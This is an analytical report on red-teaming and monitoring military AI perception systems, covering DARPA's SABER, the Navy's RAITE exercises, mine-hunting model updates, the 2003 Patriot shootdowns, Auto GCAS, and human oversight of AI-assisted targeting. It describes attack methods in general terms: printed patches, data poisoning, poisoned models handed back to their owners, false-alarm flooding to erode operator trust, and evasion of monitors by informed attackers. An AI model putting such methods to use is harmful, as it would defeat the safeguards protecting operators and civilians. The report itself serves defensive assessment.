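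SABER is meant to create such a red team. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will attack vehicles that carry several kinds of sensor, and must consider more than one sensor at a time. A prospective bidder's question mentions ground vehicles from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, with colour cameras and laser scanners, and drones with colour and thermal cameras. The attackers' information about their targets will range from full access to almost none. They may print patches, poison data, or use hacking and electronic warfare to reach the AI.

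SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a DARPA programme with four stages over about two years. Four months of planning are followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles. The third stage repeats those exercises with drones, and the last records the lessons. DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026.

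| Contractor | Contract | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $3.9 million | February 2026 |
| Lockheed Martin | Up to $4.7 million | February 2026 |
| Kitware | $4 million | May 2026 |

The figures come from Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), HigherGov's contract listing *HR001126CE029*, and Kitware (2026), which says it leads the work on physical attacks. If the schedule runs from February 2026, the ground exercises should end around March 2027 and the drone exercises around the end of that year.

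No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. That is unsurprising because the exercises should still be under way, participants need security clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

Even full results might include little about monitors, because DARPA has said that in SABER it is interested in assessing vulnerabilities but not in defence. BAE Systems, which developed the MindfuL monitor, is working on the attacking side. Two parts of the plan could still help. The exercises will experiment with how stealthy attacks are, and DARPA will judge the red team partly by whether it worsens the decisions of a human "on the loop", someone who supervises the system and can step in. Nobody has published a test of that kind on trained military operators with a fielded system.

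### The Navy's test event

The Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE) comes closer to testing monitors. The Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, a Navy laboratory in Indiana, first held it over four days in September 2023. *NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event* (Gray, 2023) describes nearly 50 people acting out an attack on a company's headquarters. Blue teams ran software to detect and track intruders, red teams tried to defeat the software, and purple teams recorded what happened. A group of students collected data for detecting anomalies in the AI's behaviour.

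Red teams got immediate feedback, invented new attacks during the event and used them at once, so the defenders faced something like the adaptive attackers that many laboratory tests leave out. One student said that some complications exposed inadequacies that the models' training hadn't accounted for. The organisers called the event a success, meaning that each team ran its tracker or its attack. Gray gives no detection or false alarm rates.

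NSWC Crane's plan for its 2025 exercise, *Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE) 2025* (2025), includes alerting the end-user among its goals. In the first of six scenarios, a camera and a radar together track drones or ground vehicles through an area with obstructed views. The defenders' second task is to know when someone has attacked them and through which sensor, and to alert a human. Identifying the sensor lets the operator know which one to stop using.

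In another scenario, attackers would poison a model and return it to its owners, who would then run it. Another would let red teams succeed by lowering an operator's confidence in a language model without making the model worse. An attacker could do that by flooding a good system with false alarms.

This was a call for participants, so it describes intentions. The companies that took part have published claims instead of measurements. ObjectSecurity, a software company, said it would use its FortiLayer product at the 2025 event to detect attacks on camera systems in real time. It also announced a poster for a naval conference in March 2026 about a monitor that analyses a model's internal activity layer by layer. The company claims "minimal overhead" and early warning of attacks, but the announcement gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or delay. Monitors of internal activity have often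 failed against attackers who knew about them, so a buyer should ask whether the red team knew how this one worked.

### Updating mine-hunting models at sea

Project AMMO, short for Automatic Target Recognition using Machine Learning Operations for Maritime Operations, deals more with drift than with attacks. The US Navy uses underwater drones to search the seabed with sonar, and a model picks out objects that look like mines. A model trained in one sea can fail in another that has a rockier bottom or different types of mine. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, hired several software companies to build tools for monitoring and retraining these models and sending updates to the drones.

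The companies involved say that updates now take days instead of months. If so, this greatly speeds up the second half of RAND's cycle, developing and deploying a fix. It helps less with the first half, noticing that the model is failing. An underwater drone can send very little data while submerged, so much of the evidence arrives only after the mission. The evidence is also one-sided, as with the drone over the road, because nobody routinely inspects the seabed where the model flagged nothing.

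Retraining on data from the field also lets an enemy poison the model, a risk that the National Academies describe for operational data in general. The enemy might, for example, scatter harmless objects shaped like its own mines so that a retrained model learns to ignore that shape. Retraining a model in a few days leaves little time to check where each example came from. Testing every new version on a fixed set of trusted sonar images would catch an update that no longer detects a known type of mine.

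### Patriot: two wrong classifications in 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. In 2003 it used rules written by engineers, with no machine learning. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

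A British board of inquiry examined the first case. The Patriot crew saw a track that the system had labelled as an anti-radiation missile coming towards them, and the Tornado hadn't answered the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide. They lacked several things that could have made them doubt the label:

- Much of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
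- The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, when much narrower rules would have suited the threat from Iraq.
- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, but not to identify false alarms.

The board also found that the Tornado's identification equipment probably had a fault that its crew didn't know about. A health check with a cockpit warning might have prevented the accident. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

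The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and pointed out that friendly flights had far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a war with some 60 Patriot units, and the units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. A unit could therefore have misjudged a friendly aircraft on more than two million occasions. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce about two mistakes on average. The board also noted that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator control, which would require changes to displays and training as well as software.

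The crew complied with a false alarm, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. A monitor might have helped by warning them that the track was in an area where friendly aircraft were returning, or that the unit had lost contact with the other radars. The warning would have had to appear within a minute, on a display that showed symbols instead of pictures.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts limited uses such as air defence with proposals to extend trained AI to cities and ground combat, where its behaviour outside its training conditions can't be reliably predicted. The contrast is fair, but the Patriot cases show that fixed rules also fail in conditions their designers didn't plan for.

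### Auto GCAS: a system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to operational F-16 fighters in 2014, doesn't use machine learning either. It protects against a pilot who flies into the ground because of disorientation, distraction or loss of consciousness in a hard turn. It works as follows:

1. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up hard.
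2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. When the path comes too close to the ground, it takes control and carries out the manoeuvre.
4. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it at any time.

The designers ranked their aims in an unusual order: first do no harm, then don't impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The system therefore acts later than an alert pilot would, which gives the pilot time to pull up first. The few cases that remain are mostly real emergencies. Acting late keeps false alarms rare without missing many crashes, because the system can accurately predict the ground's position from physics and a map. An enemy also can't change the terrain to fool the system. Monitors for AI seldom have such a dependable signal.

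Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues used interviews and surveys to study how much test pilots and, later, operational F-16 pilots trusted Auto GCAS. The pilots generally viewed it favourably. Reports of aircraft it had saved increased their trust, but they worried that it would activate needlessly or interfere with their flying. The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness and couldn't have responded to a warning.

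These studies recorded what pilots said about a system that mostly worked, so they can't show how trust would recover after a fatal error. But their findings agree with the experiments on false alarms, and they support designing systems from the start to avoid nuisance interventions. Pilots can also quickly tell whether an intervention was justified, because they can see the ground.

### Will a human in the loop notice?

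An argument published in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, is that a human in the loop will notice an attack because the trick that fools the model doesn't fool a person. The premise is largely right for patches, since a truck with a printed sheet on its roof still looks like a truck in the raw video.

But the argument assumes that the person looks at the right picture. In RAND's scenario, the military wants AI because people can analyse only a small share of the images themselves. They review the AI's detections to confirm them. This review catches decoys, but an attack that successfully hides a truck produces no detection, so nobody is asked to look at that image.

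Dividing attention has a similar effect. Suppose an operator supervises five drones, looking at each feed for five seconds in turn, and a truck stays in one drone's view for five seconds. The operator has only a 40 per cent chance of looking at that feed while the truck is in view, and will often see it for just a moment. A monitor that directed the operator to the right feed could help a great deal, provided its false alarms didn't direct them to the wrong feeds.

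People can't see some attacks, such as faint pixel changes, and only trained analysts can read radar images well. The experiments on wrong advice showed that the AI's answer also influences people who look for themselves. The Patriot crew had the final decision, but they saw the machine's interpretation and not the aircraft.

#### The pace of AI-assisted targeting

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports what three of them said.

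Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She also said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty warned that the faster process makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

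Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to consider not just how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He pointed out that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output.

Adversarial examples demonstrate Chapa's last point. The Pentagon's wish for speed is also documented. Its 2023 AI strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. The claim that people can't keep up is a judgement by informed critics, some of whom represent organisations that campaign on the issue. Oliverio reports no measurements of how often military operators accept wrong recommendations, or how that changes when they have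 less time. The laboratory evidence makes the concern plausible, but most of it comes from civilians doing unfamiliar tasks.

If AI cuts the time spent collecting and sorting images from hours to minutes, a commander could use some of the time saved to check the raw picture before a strike. That would depend on orders and workload, and no detector can enforce it. A system could record what the person saw, which alerts were on the screen and how long the person had before approving the strike. Investigators could then answer Klasing's question from the log, and engineers could find out whether operators who received an alert had time to act on it.
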